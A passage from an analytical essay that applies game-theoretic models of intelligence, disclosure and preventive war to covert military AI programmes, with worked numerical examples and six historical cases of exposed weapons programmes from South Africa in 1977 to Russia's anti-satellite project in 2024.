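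The builder's payoff is 1 for an undisturbed bomb, 0 for a destroyed one, w for refraining and living in peace, and r for refraining and being attacked anyway. If w + r is less than 1, the builder wants the bomb badly, and the watcher's behaviour changes when the accuracy of its signal passes (1 − r) / (1 − r + w). Below this cut-off, the watcher always attacks after a "bomb" signal and sometimes attacks even after "no bomb". Above it, the watcher never attacks after "no bomb" and sometimes holds back even after "bomb". If w + r is at least 1, the builder is fairly content without a bomb, and the watcher follows the second, more cautious pattern at every level of accuracy.

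In Jelnov and colleagues' example, w is 0.15, r is 0.1 and the builder has a 90 percent chance of being the high-cost kind. The watcher gets 0.7 for destroying a real bomb and 0.2 for a mistaken strike. The intelligence system is 80 percent accurate, as in the middle row below. The other rows use the same formulas with different accuracies. The two columns on signals apply when the builder keeps its facilities shut.

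| Accuracy | Builder builds | Attack after "no bomb" | Attack after "bomb" | Attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 37.5% | 100% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 0% | 90% | 9% |

The cut-off in this example is about 86 percent. (The article prints 0.818, but its own formula gives 0.857, and the slip does not affect the conclusions.)

As the watcher's intelligence improves, the builder at first becomes more likely to build. When the intelligence is mediocre, the watcher distrusts a report that finds no programme and often attacks anyway. Better intelligence makes the watcher trust such a report more, so a builder that escapes detection is safer from attack. Once the intelligence passes a certain accuracy, the builder's chance of escaping detection is too small and it mostly gives up building.

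The watcher is cautious above the cut-off for a similar reason. The builder rarely dares to build there, so a "bomb" signal may well be an error. In the example, the watcher thinks the signal has only a 53 percent chance of being right, however accurate the system becomes. Below the cut-off, 53 percent is the chance that a bomb exists after the system has reported "no bomb". This is why the watcher in the middle row attacks 37.5 percent of the time when there is no bomb and its spies have correctly said so.

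Better intelligence never leaves either side worse off in this model, and the builder can gain because it is attacked less often. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a builder might therefore want to leak information to the watcher. Very good spying also removes the reason to allow inspections, because a builder without a bomb can count on the watcher's spies to clear it. Even the low-cost type of builder then refuses inspections.

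Neither side in this model discloses anything, because both already know α, but the model still suggests when disclosure might help. A state with excellent intelligence could gain a lot by correcting a rival's belief that its intelligence is poor. A state with mediocre intelligence might gain nothing by showing that its intelligence is slightly better than the rival thought, and could even make building more attractive to the rival.

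### Escaping notice, and running out of patience

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) ask when a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power leads to war. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment might go undetected, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

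The condition under which Debs and Monteiro call the intelligence "sufficiently informative" is short:

(1 − p) × G ≤ k

The state refrains from investing if (1 − p)G ≤ k, where p is the chance that the rival detects the investment, G is the future gain from it and k is its cost. If a programme would bring a gain of 10 and cost 3, the rival needs at least a 70 percent chance of detecting it to deter the state. A cheaper programme, such as a small team adapting an existing AI model, is harder to deter. If the gain were the same but the cost were 1, the rival would need at least a 90 percent chance.

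Debs and Monteiro also consider investments that are worth their price but would shift power too little to justify a preventive war. A state makes these investments and its rival tolerates them, whatever the intelligence shows. Many military AI programmes are probably of this kind. A better target-recognition model is worth building, for example, but hardly any government would start a war to stop one. To deter such programmes, a rival would need a milder penalty that it was willing to impose.

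*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time. A weapons programme has to get through an early and a late stage, and in each period it may or may not make progress. The watcher sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing. It attacks at once if it learns that the programme is in the late stage.

If the watcher attacks only on such clear evidence, the chance that the builder eventually gets its weapon is

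λ / (λ + σ − λσ)

where λ is the chance in each period that a late-stage programme succeeds, and σ is the chance in each period that the watcher learns the stage. The two are in a race. With λ at 20 percent, raising σ from 20 to 80 percent cuts the builder's chance from 56 to 24 percent.

A real watcher may not wait for clear evidence. Suppose an early-stage programme has a 10 percent chance of advancing in each period and a late-stage one has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. After one period without news, the watcher should put the chance that the programme is in the late stage at 7 percent. That estimate rises to 20 percent after five periods and levels off at about 26 percent. If the late stage is the slower one, the estimate keeps rising towards 100 percent. The watcher may eventually lose patience and attack a programme that never left the early stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken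 war.

Suspicion levels off in the first case because a late-stage programme would probably have produced a weapon by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would notice the weapon immediately. That assumption is reasonable for a state that tests a nuclear bomb. But if the owner of an AI system never shows it, the lack of a visible weapon is not evidence that the programme is still at an early stage. With the same numbers, the watcher should think it 41 percent likely after five silent periods that the programme has passed the early stage, and the figure would keep rising.

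Monitoring can also help the builder. A watcher that learns a programme is still in the early stage relaxes and gives the builder more time. Bas and Coe therefore warn that policies to improve monitoring may encourage proliferation, mainly when monitoring is poor and the watcher is impatient. Otherwise, better monitoring generally makes proliferation less likely but war more likely, because the watcher catches and attacks more late-stage programmes.

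In this model, no level of monitoring deters the builder. Unless the two sides reach a deal, the builder invests whenever it can, because the watcher will not attack an early-stage programme and a late-stage one is too close to success to abandon. Exposure stops programmes by prompting the watcher to attack them.

Bas and Coe compared their predictions with the history of nuclear programmes, including 22 episodes in one test. They found that a programme's progress, and intelligence agencies' estimates of it, explain most of what happened between states pursuing nuclear weapons and their possible attackers. They had to rely mostly on American estimates because they had none from other potential attackers, such as Israel, except where the United States shared its intelligence.

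### Why a rival may refuse to prove that it has stopped

If exposure does persuade a rival to stop, the other side will want proof. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying. The same monitoring can reveal where a state keeps its forces and how an enemy might attack them. In simplified notation, an agreement is possible only if

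T(assure) ≤ T(safe)

where T(assure) is the least transparency that would convince the other side, and T(safe) is the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. If proof requires more openness than is safe, both sides may prefer a deal and still go on arming. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

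This helps explain why opening up to inspectors might harm the builder so much in Jelnov and colleagues' model. A government that isn't hiding a bomb programme may still have many other secrets to keep from foreign inspectors. The problem could be worse for AI. To confirm that a data centre was not training a military model, inspectors might need to examine its chips, software and records of what it had been running. They would learn a good deal about its commercial secrets and how to sabotage it.

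### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An intelligence agency wants to know whether a rival has a particular kind of covert military AI programme. Before looking, it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has one. If there is a programme, the agency has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If there is none, the agency has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. It now reports a detection.

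The chance that a detection is correct depends on how common covert programmes are, as well as on the agency's methods. An agency might detect 80 percent of programmes and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of cases without one. If 100 out of 1,000 cases have a programme, it detects 80 of them and raises 45 false alarms, so 64 percent of its detections are correct. If only 20 have a programme, the same methods detect 16 and raise 49 false alarms, so only about 25 percent are correct.

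A second source helps a great deal if it is independent. With the same rates, a second detection would raise a probability of 64 percent to about 97 percent, and one of 25 percent to about 84 percent. Two analysts studying the same satellite picture would not count as independent sources, because whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

Successful deterrence makes later alarms less reliable. If past disclosures have frightened most rivals out of building, the prior chance that a rival is building might fall from 10 to 2 percent, and a larger share of alarms would then be false. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the watcher hesitates over a "bomb" signal from an excellent intelligence system for the same reason.

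Now take the rival's side, and suppose that the programme is real. It is worth 10 to the rival if it survives. If someone stops it, the rival ends up 20 worse off than if it had never started. The rival thinks that detection would lead to action against the programme half the time. If d is the chance of detection that the rival believes it faces, the programme's expected value is

10 × (1 − 0.5d) − 20 × 0.5d = 10 − 15d

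When the rival believes the detection rate is 50 percent, it values the programme at 2.5 and proceeds. A disclosure then persuades it that the rate is 80 percent, which lowers the value to −2, so it stops. Later it hides the programme better and believes that the rate has fallen to 40 percent. The value rises to 4 and the rival starts again. The value is zero at a rate of two-thirds, so a disclosure that raised the rival's estimate from 50 to 60 percent would not have stopped the programme.

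The rival's estimate of how likely detection is to lead to action matters just as much. The last column below shows the results if it puts that chance at only 30 percent.

| Believed chance of detection | Programme's value if action follows half the time | Programme's value if action follows 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | −2.0 | 2.8 |

In the last column the rival always proceeds. With these payoffs, a rival that thinks the chance of action is below one-third will go ahead even if it is certain of being detected. A government that exposes a programme and then does nothing may lead the rival to expect inaction again, making the government's next disclosure a weaker deterrent.

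### Bluffs, proof and silence

The example assumed that a disclosure could raise the rival's belief that its programme had been detected from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose the rival starts at 50 percent and receives a private message that reads only "we know what you are doing". A government that had detected nothing could send the same message just as easily, so the rival has no reason to change its estimate.

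Details the rival can check solve this problem. A bluffer guessing among 20 plausible sites would have only a 1 in 20 chance of naming the right one. If the message names the right site, the rival should now think it about 95 percent likely that the other side has seen the programme.

Making a vague claim publicly might make it somewhat more believable, because a government that turns out to be wrong embarrasses itself in front of its own voters. Jelnov and colleagues cite work by Schultz on 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980, which found that democracies bluffed less when they made threats and that their rivals were less likely to resist. However, a claim to have discovered a secret AI laboratory is harder for voters to check than a threat of war, because they can see when a government backs down but may never find out whether the laboratory existed.

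Revealing details that the rival can check endangers the source, and the most convincing details tend to be the most dangerous. Repeating a project name that 300 people know proves fairly little and exposes nobody in particular. Repeating the result of a failed test that only six people know is close to proof, but it gives the rival's security service six suspects. If the service finds the source, the rival may conclude that its chance of detection has dropped to 40 percent and resume work, as in the example. The disclosure would then have paused the programme for about as long as it took to find the source. That could still be worthwhile if the pause covered a dangerous few months, such as a crisis in which the weapon might have been used.

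Naming one site also affects what the rival believes about its unnamed sites. Suppose the rival has two sites and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other side has seen each of them. The other side then names only the first. If the rival expects it to reveal everything it has found, the rival will conclude that the second site has not been seen. If the rival expects it to hold back half of what it finds, the rival's estimate of the chance that the second site has been seen falls from 50 to 33 percent. On the payoffs used above, the value of the programme at that site rises from 2.5 to 5. The disclosure may shut down the first site but make the rival more confident in the second.

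When a government reveals that it has detected one of a rival's two covert sites, the effect on the other site depends on how the rival thinks the first was found. A photograph of one building suggests that somebody happened to look there, whereas a page from the ministry's budget suggests that the government can read about both sites. The budget page would therefore deter more widely, but it would also help the rival find the leak. The government could instead say that it knows of "several sites" without naming any, but a government that was bluffing could say the same.

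A state's past habits affect how much a rival can infer from its silence. If the state announces every programme it detects, a rival that hears nothing can assume its own programme has gone unnoticed. If the state discloses only one detection in five, a rival that initially put the chance of detection at 50 percent should still put it at 44 percent after hearing nothing. Occasional disclosure therefore leaves rivals in more doubt than regular disclosure, which fits Lewis's advice to reveal secret weapons only now and then. However, the state then passes up most of its chances to deter directly.

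### Assumptions that fit AI badly

Jelnov and colleagues, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe all assume that both sides know how good the watcher's intelligence is. Disclosure is interesting because rivals usually don't know this, so these models cannot show whether a disclosure would change a rival's beliefs or by how much. The watcher may not know how good its intelligence is either. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty makes war less likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders and their advisers exaggerate how precise their information is, as they often do. Schub finds this error most common where the officials who run diplomacy have no part in the estimates, and where the leader has no combat experience. In the worked example, an agency that thought its false-alarm rate was 5 percent when it was really 20 percent would put the chance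 that its detection was right at 64 percent instead of the correct 31 percent.

In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the builder also cannot influence the signal. They acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could let the builder conceal where it is building, or whether it is building at all. For software this is a large omission, since better hiding may be the easiest response to exposure. The worked example includes better hiding, but only as a single step. In reality the watcher would respond by looking harder, and it isn't obvious which side would gain.

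The models also assume that the watcher can carry out an attack and survive it. Jelnov and colleagues have in mind limited strikes like Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which killed 11 people. They assume that a strike will destroy the bomb and that the attacker will mostly suffer a loss of legitimacy. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk war with a nuclear power, and it might miss copies of the model stored elsewhere. The chance that detection leads to action is therefore probably low, and in the worked example, detection stops mattering when that chance is low.

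Changing the assumption about what the watcher wants can reverse the value of openness. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with one that Baliga and Sjöström published in 2008. In the 2008 model, the relevant strong state would attack a weak state only if the weak state lacked a weapon that would deter the attack. The weak state can therefore protect itself by keeping others unsure whether it has the weapon, and more ambiguity makes it less likely to build one. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the builder never gains from ambiguity, because less reliable intelligence makes the watcher more willing to attack. A government considering whether to expose a rival's AI programme would therefore need to know why the rival is hiding it. Exposure could spoil a planned surprise. But if the rival is hiding how little it has and relying on others to fear the worst, exposure could give it a reason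 to build a real capability.

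## What happened when covert weapons programmes were exposed

Governments have exposed one another's secret weapons programmes for decades, so we can compare the theory with how the targets responded. In two of the six cases below, other governments objected to a nuclear test that looked imminent, and the test did not take place. Exposure alone does not seem to have ended the programme in any of the six cases.

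### South Africa's Kalahari test site, 1977

South Africa began work on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining. By 1977 its engineers had drilled two deep shafts at Vastrap, a test range in the Kalahari Desert, and had built a full-scale device. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that the device had no highly enriched uranium core because the country's plant had not yet made enough. The engineers planned a rehearsal in August 1977 with a depleted uranium core, which would not explode, and a real test in 1978.

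A Soviet satellite found South Africa's secret nuclear test site on 30 July 1977. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then wrote to President Carter, asking him to help prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state. Britain's prime minister received a similar letter dated 8 August, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. Moscow also approached France and West Germany. At about the same time, the Soviet news agency TASS publicly accused Israel, the United States and other NATO countries of helping South Africa to build the bomb.

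The United States at first had no evidence of its own. Acting Secretary of State Christopher's draft reply to Brezhnev of 10 August, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), asks for the site's coordinates, size and layout. It also complains that Moscow issued a press statement while raising so serious a matter.

Three days later American officials had checked for themselves. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, advised the acting secretary that South Africa had probably built an underground test site. He did not expect to learn enough in the near term to be certain about the site or to know whether a test was imminent. The Nuclear Museum quotes an American official who was "99 percent certain" that the construction was for an atomic test, but the cables are more cautious. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), sent to the embassy in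 Tokyo on 22 August, describes an explosives programme as likely and adds that nothing suggested an imminent test. The Soviet warning was therefore right about the site but overstated how close South Africa was to having a bomb.

Farley wanted to act at once despite the doubt, because he thought waiting might make a test more likely. He planned to ask France, which was supplying South Africa's power reactors, to join a demand for an inspection within days. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley also saw that South Africa might refuse the inspection but dismantle the site without ever admitting what it was for. He thought this could be acceptable if South Africa also promised not to test, opened its nuclear plants to inspectors and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carson's work on secret wars would support allowing this kind of quiet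 retreat.

The United States soon asked South Africa for less. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), dated 19 August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told his diplomats not to press so hard for an inspection that South Africa became intransigent. For the time being, the United States would accept South Africa's assurances that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would not test any. A week later the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent its embassies a statement along these lines.

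The assurances about the site and the country's intentions were false. The promise not to test seems to have held, and it was also the easiest for other countries to check. The one scare came in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion near the southern tip of Africa. A panel appointed by Carter thought the flash was probably something else, but several American agencies and laboratories disagreed. The head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation later pointed out that the country had no complete device with enriched uranium until that November.

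Public pressure also provoked some defiance. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, the South African minister Owen Horwood told a party congress that if the country wished to do other things with its nuclear potential it would "jolly well do so". The foreign minister immediately repeated the assurances, and Horwood had to explain himself.

South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, an assessment from the spring of 1978, allowed that the site might never have been a test site, but considered it more likely that South Africa had altered it after the exposure and had probably suspended its plans to test. It also warned that South Africa could still set off a small nuclear explosion in the capped shafts and would probably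 continue designing weapons.

Exposure of the desert test site certainly prevented South Africa's rehearsal, but it probably did not delay the bomb. The enrichment plant delivered its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978, and the country had enough for a device only in November 1979. A chemical accident shut the plant in August 1979, and engineers did not withdraw enriched uranium from it again until July 1981. South Africa completed its first deliverable weapon in 1982. The supply of enriched uranium seems to have determined when the bomb was ready, and exposing the test site had not stopped the plant.

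Pressure through suppliers may have backfired. South Africa wanted to import about 100 special compressors for a commercial enrichment plant, but Western governments blocked the exports, so it switched to a simpler design. The 1978 assessment suggests that the new buildings may have improved its overall ability to enrich uranium to high levels.

Moscow raised the matter again in March 1978. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces the exchange. The Soviet side said that South Africa was continuing its weapons work and was building another test site and a reactor to make plutonium for weapons. The Americans replied that they knew of no such site or reactor, and that their information did not lead them to conclude that South Africa was breaking its word. The Soviet side was right that weapons work was continuing, since South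 Africa built another, smaller device that year, but Barletta and Ellington list neither the extra site nor the reactor.

*U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes the most accurate forecast in the files, an American assessment of 18 August 1977 which concluded that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. Richelson also shows that in the 1980s Washington could not tell how far the programme had got. The exposure was not necessarily the reason, since South Africa had kept its enrichment process secret since 1970.

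South Africa eventually built six bombs. Its strategy, adopted in April 1978, was to reveal them in stages if it had to. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having a bomb. If enemies threatened its territory, it would consider privately telling powers such as the United States, in the hope that they would intervene. If that failed, it might test a bomb openly. Under this strategy, some outside suspicion was not entirely a disadvantage. In 1988 the state arms company Armscor returned to Vastrap, built a hangar over one of the old shafts and checked that the shaft was still usable.

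President de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled in 1990. He explained why in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). There was a ceasefire in Angola, 50,000 Cuban troops were to leave, the Cold War was over, and the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. He did not mention the exposure of 1977. Foreign disapproval clearly mattered to him, but it took more than a decade to contribute to disarmament, and by then South Africa's security situation had also changed.

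### India's preparations at Pokhran, 1995 and 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. In late 1995, American satellites photographed activity at the same test range, Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The evidence was poor. An analyst described the photographs as "clear as mud" in the ITAIN Division's *India Update 19951215* (1995, quoted in Burr, 2013), an email between American officials who were puzzled by some cables at the site.

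The United States raised the matter anyway. NDTV reports from the same papers that intelligence agencies alerted the Clinton administration by 10 December, and that the administration then spent weeks pressing India, directly and through allies. Ambassador Frank Wisner demanded that India stop the preparations, and the United States gave India satellite pictures to support its case.

The approach soon became public. On 15 December the *New York Times* published a story based on information from American intelligence officials. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* says Wisner was still travelling when it appeared. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, then publicly denied that India intended to go nuclear. Geospatial World credits the leak with an immediate effect, but the leak and the diplomacy came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

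The leak did allow outsiders to check the story. Gupta and Pabian (1997), in *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert*, combined commercial satellite pictures with news reports and scientific articles. They treated the affair as a trial run for disputes under a future ban on nuclear tests, and also made findings about India's earlier testing. Once a government has said roughly where to look, private analysts can sometimes do much of the checking without access to its classified intelligence.

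By 24 January 1996 the administration had concluded that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao would probably not authorise a test in the near future. American pressure may have changed his mind, or he may still have been undecided. The photographs could show that engineers were preparing a site, but not whether Rao had decided to use it. Either way, the restraint did not outlast his government. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* records that his successor, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, authorised a test in 1996, but his government fell within days and the test did not happen. Vajpayee returned to office in March 1998, and India tested in May, about 29 months after the American warning.

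This time Washington gave no warning, because it did not see the tests coming. People often blame the earlier disclosure. According to Clark (2021), an account of the episode in an intelligence journal, the Indian side responded to Wisner's demand by asking why the United States expected a test. Any convincing answer would have told Indian engineers what to hide. Later accounts of the 1998 preparations describe crews who worked at night and returned their machines to the same spots by morning.

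The disclosure probably does not deserve all the blame. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the failure mainly to reduced analysis of pictures of Pokhran. It finds little excuse for surprise, since Vajpayee had said publicly, the day before taking office, that he would exercise the nuclear option. The United States had also missed India's 1974 test, which came before any such disclosure. State Department analysts had suspected since 1972 that India was preparing a test, but The Hindu reports that India was perhaps a low priority for a government preoccupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports from another set of declassified papers that American agencies could have given their leaders much more detailed assessments.

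The 1995 disclosure probably made it easier for India to hide its later test preparations, though American inattention may have mattered as much. A government that shows a rival its satellite pictures should expect to need more analysts afterwards, but the United States seems to have had fewer. The failure to detect the preparations in 1998 had consequences beyond India, because Pakistan carried out its own nuclear tests later that May.

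### Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, 2009

Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence had watched the site for some time before their leaders said anything. On 21 September 2009 Iran, apparently having learned that the West knew, wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to declare a new enrichment plant. Four days later President Obama, Prime Minister Brown and President Sarkozy announced the discovery together in Pittsburgh. Obama argued that the plant's size and layout did not fit a peaceful programme. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but possibly enough for a weapon.

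The claim was easy to confirm, since Iran had admitted that the Fordow plant existed, and inspectors visited within about a month. Iran still denied it wanted a bomb. The exposure helped build support for further UN sanctions in 2010. It also ended Fordow's usefulness as a secret site, but the mountain still protected the plant from most bombs. Iran finished it and was enriching uranium there by early 2012.

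Later changes at Fordow followed diplomacy and force. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium there in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019. By late 2022 it was enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 American aircraft attacked Fordow with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets. International inspectors had still not returned at the end of that year, so outsiders could not verify what remained.

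The countries that exposed Iran's plant in 2009 gained substantially, through inspections and a stronger diplomatic position, but Iran did not abandon the project. Without the exposure, Iran might have had a working plant that nobody inspected.

### Hezbollah's precision-missile sites, 2017 to 2019

Israel began its campaign before it named any site. Riemer and Sobelman recount that the head of military intelligence said at a public conference in 2017 that Iran was setting up factories for precision weapons in Lebanon and Yemen. Press reports of a possible Israeli strike caused something of a war scare, which peaked during a large military exercise that September. Later that month the army's chief of staff said that no precision capability in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets. Work may have stalled, but by early 2018 Israel was worried again.

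In September 2018 Prime Minister Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of Beirut with three alleged missile conversion sites. A senior Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah cleared the sites within days and had to find new ones. Lebanon's foreign minister took ambassadors around the area soon afterwards, and they saw no missiles. The tour could not settle whether the accusation was true, because the ambassadors would have seen much the same thing if Hezbollah had already cleared the sites.

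Netanyahu's broader aim was to get other governments to put pressure on Iran and Hezbollah, but Israel had only limited success. It asked the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, to press the Lebanese government, and it kept publishing new intelligence. The disclosure disrupted the sites, but Hezbollah continued the project. Most of this evidence comes from Israeli officials and former Israeli intelligence officers, who may overestimate the delay.

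Israel did not bomb the workshops because Hezbollah had made clear that it would punish attacks inside Lebanon. Disclosure let Israel act without crossing that line. In Syria, where Israel had more freedom, it combined force with disclosure against a network that Hezbollah and Iran were building near the Israeli border. In 2015 it killed commanders who were allegedly in charge. This stalled the work for a while, much as publishing the map had in Beirut, though it did more harm. The network's sponsors later resumed the work, and Israel then published the names and photographs of the network's leaders, with maps and surveillance footage, in a March 2019 release called "The Golan File".

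The missile campaign continued after 2019, and Netanyahu showed the UN more alleged sites in Beirut in September 2020. In the autumn of 2024, Israel fought a full-scale war against Hezbollah and bombed its missile stores. That war grew out of the conflict in Gaza rather than the disclosures, but it suggests that seven years of publicity had not removed the threat as Israel saw it.

### Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, 2014 to 2019

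The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials privately told Russia in 2013 that they believed it was breaking the treaty. In July 2014 the State Department made the accusation publicly but did not name the missile. Russia replied that it did not know which one the Americans meant.

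An official in Moscow could have known which missile Washington meant. Washington's vagueness protected American sources, but it also let Russia deny the charge without explaining anything and gave allies little to judge it by. Washington named the missile as the 9M729 only in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that its range was under 500 kilometres.

In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, described how Russia had allegedly got around the treaty. He said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a vehicle. NATO backed the American finding the next month, and Washington gave Russia 60 days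 to return to compliance. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers what it described as the missile's launch tube, but this could not establish the missile's range. The treaty ended that August.

Russia had already begun deploying the missile. By the time the treaty ended, about six years of private complaints, public accusations and finally a threat to leave it had produced no visible retreat. The threat was weak because leaving freed both Russia and the United States to build such missiles openly. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine.

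### Russia's nuclear anti-satellite project, 2024

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, gave a vague public warning about a serious threat to national security. The White House confirmed the next day that the warning was about a Russian anti-satellite weapon. Officials said that Russia was developing the weapon but had not deployed it, and press reports described a nuclear device intended for orbit. A nuclear explosion in space could disable large numbers of satellites, including Russia's own.

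The White House had planned to approach Russia privately before publishing anything. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said intelligence agencies thought this could be much more effective, but it was no longer possible after Turner's statement. American diplomats reportedly asked China and India to use their influence in Moscow, which was sensible because both countries have satellites to lose.

President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that called on states not to develop such weapons for orbit. American officials then described a Russian satellite in an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia said the satellite was there to test electronics, and the officials believed the tests could help Russia develop the weapon. Journalists identified the satellite as Cosmos 2553, launched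 in February 2022. In April 2025 satellite-tracking companies reported that it appeared to have been spinning out of control.

A faulty satellite is weak evidence of whether Russia gave up the weapon, and no public evidence by then showed that it had cancelled the project or put a nuclear device in orbit. If Russia never deploys the weapon, the warning might be part of the reason, but the weapon might also not have worked, or Russia might never have meant to deploy it. Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these explanations is right.

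### Comparing the outcomes

The table distinguishes delaying some activity from ending a programme, because accounts of successful exposure tend to treat them as the same. "Unclear" means the public evidence is inconclusive.

| Case | Public or private | Threat behind it | Activity delayed | Programme ended | Hiding improved | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Private, with public accusations at once | Loss of nuclear cooperation | Yes, the planned rehearsal | Not until 1990, for wider reasons | Unclear | No military response |
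| India, 1995 | Private, leaked within days | Diplomatic pressure and likely sanctions | Probably, by up to 29 months | No | Probably | None at the time |
| Fordow, 2009 | Public, after Iran's own declaration | Sanctions, and force in the background | Unclear | No; enrichment stopped from 2015 to 2019 under an agreement | Unclear | Sanctions; bombing in 2025 |
| Hezbollah, 2017–19 | Public | Implied Israeli attack | Yes, briefly | No | Moved to new sites | War scare in 2017 |
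| 9M729, 2013–19 | Private, then public | American withdrawal from the treaty | No visible delay | No | Unclear | Treaty ended |
| Anti-satellite project, 2024 | Public before the planned private approach | No specific public threat | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Russian veto at the UN |

The South African and Indian cases are the most encouraging, and in both the government called off a nuclear test. A test needs a prepared site and happens at a particular moment, and a government can cancel it without giving up the weapon. This fits Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence. The two cases are less encouraging for military AI, because engineers can test most software indoors, and a rival may never find a visible test site like the Kalahari shafts to complain about.

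South Africa and India also wanted things that Washington could withhold. Russia had much less to lose in this way, and neither Russian case shows a clear halt. The Russian cases resemble a confrontation between the United States and China more than the others do, but two cases are weak evidence for a rule about great powers.

These cases do not establish that private warnings work better than public ones. Both postponements followed a private warning, but the 9M729 dispute also began privately, without result. The South African and Indian warnings also became public within days. If either government gave way partly because of the publicity, a purely private message might have failed.

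### What six cases cannot show

The most successful private warnings may be missing from the historical record. If a government quietly drops a programme after a rival's ambassador warns it, both sides have reasons to say nothing, and there is no weapon for historians to investigate. Even the South African affair, which newspapers covered at the time, took decades to document. The State Department didn't release its cable of 22 August 1977 until 2018, and it released only part of it.

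Publicly known cases could badly understate how often private warnings work. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments privately warn 20 rivals, and 12 of them stop without the public ever hearing about it. The other eight carry on, and the accusers eventually expose six of them in public. A historian who studied the known cases would find six failures out of six, although the warnings had worked 60 percent of the time.

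Governments also choose which programmes to expose, and their choices could bias the record in either direction. Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders shared what they knew when they thought a programme could still be reversed. If other governments do the same, the public cases include too many programmes that were likely to be reversed. But a government may also go public because its private complaints have failed, as Washington did over the 9M729, which would bias the record towards programmes that were unlikely to be reversed. Six cases, picked partly because people remember them, are too few to show which bias is larger.

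Exposure is also rarely the only pressure on a programme. South Africa faced an end to nuclear cooperation, Iran faced sanctions and later bombs, and Hezbollah knew that Israel might attack. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require a similar programme whose owner faced the same penalties but did not know that it had been detected. No such comparison exists for any of these six. The comparison with Syria comes closest, because Israel used different mixes of force and publicity against the same opponents, but the projects and the local dangers also differed.

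Whether exposure appears to have worked also depends on when the case is judged. An observer in early 1978 could have called the Kalahari exposure a success, since South Africa had abandoned the site and promised not to test. But South Africa had a deliverable bomb by 1982, and by the end of 1991 it had none. India also looked deterred in 1996, but it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It is similarly early to judge the anti-satellite case, and any conclusion drawn now may not hold.

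All six accusations also seem to have been at least partly right, though the public cannot check much of the evidence in the Hezbollah and anti-satellite cases. A fair sample would include false alarms, such as the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Leaving them out makes exposure look safer for the accuser than it is, because a government deciding whether to make an accusation does not yet know whether it is right.

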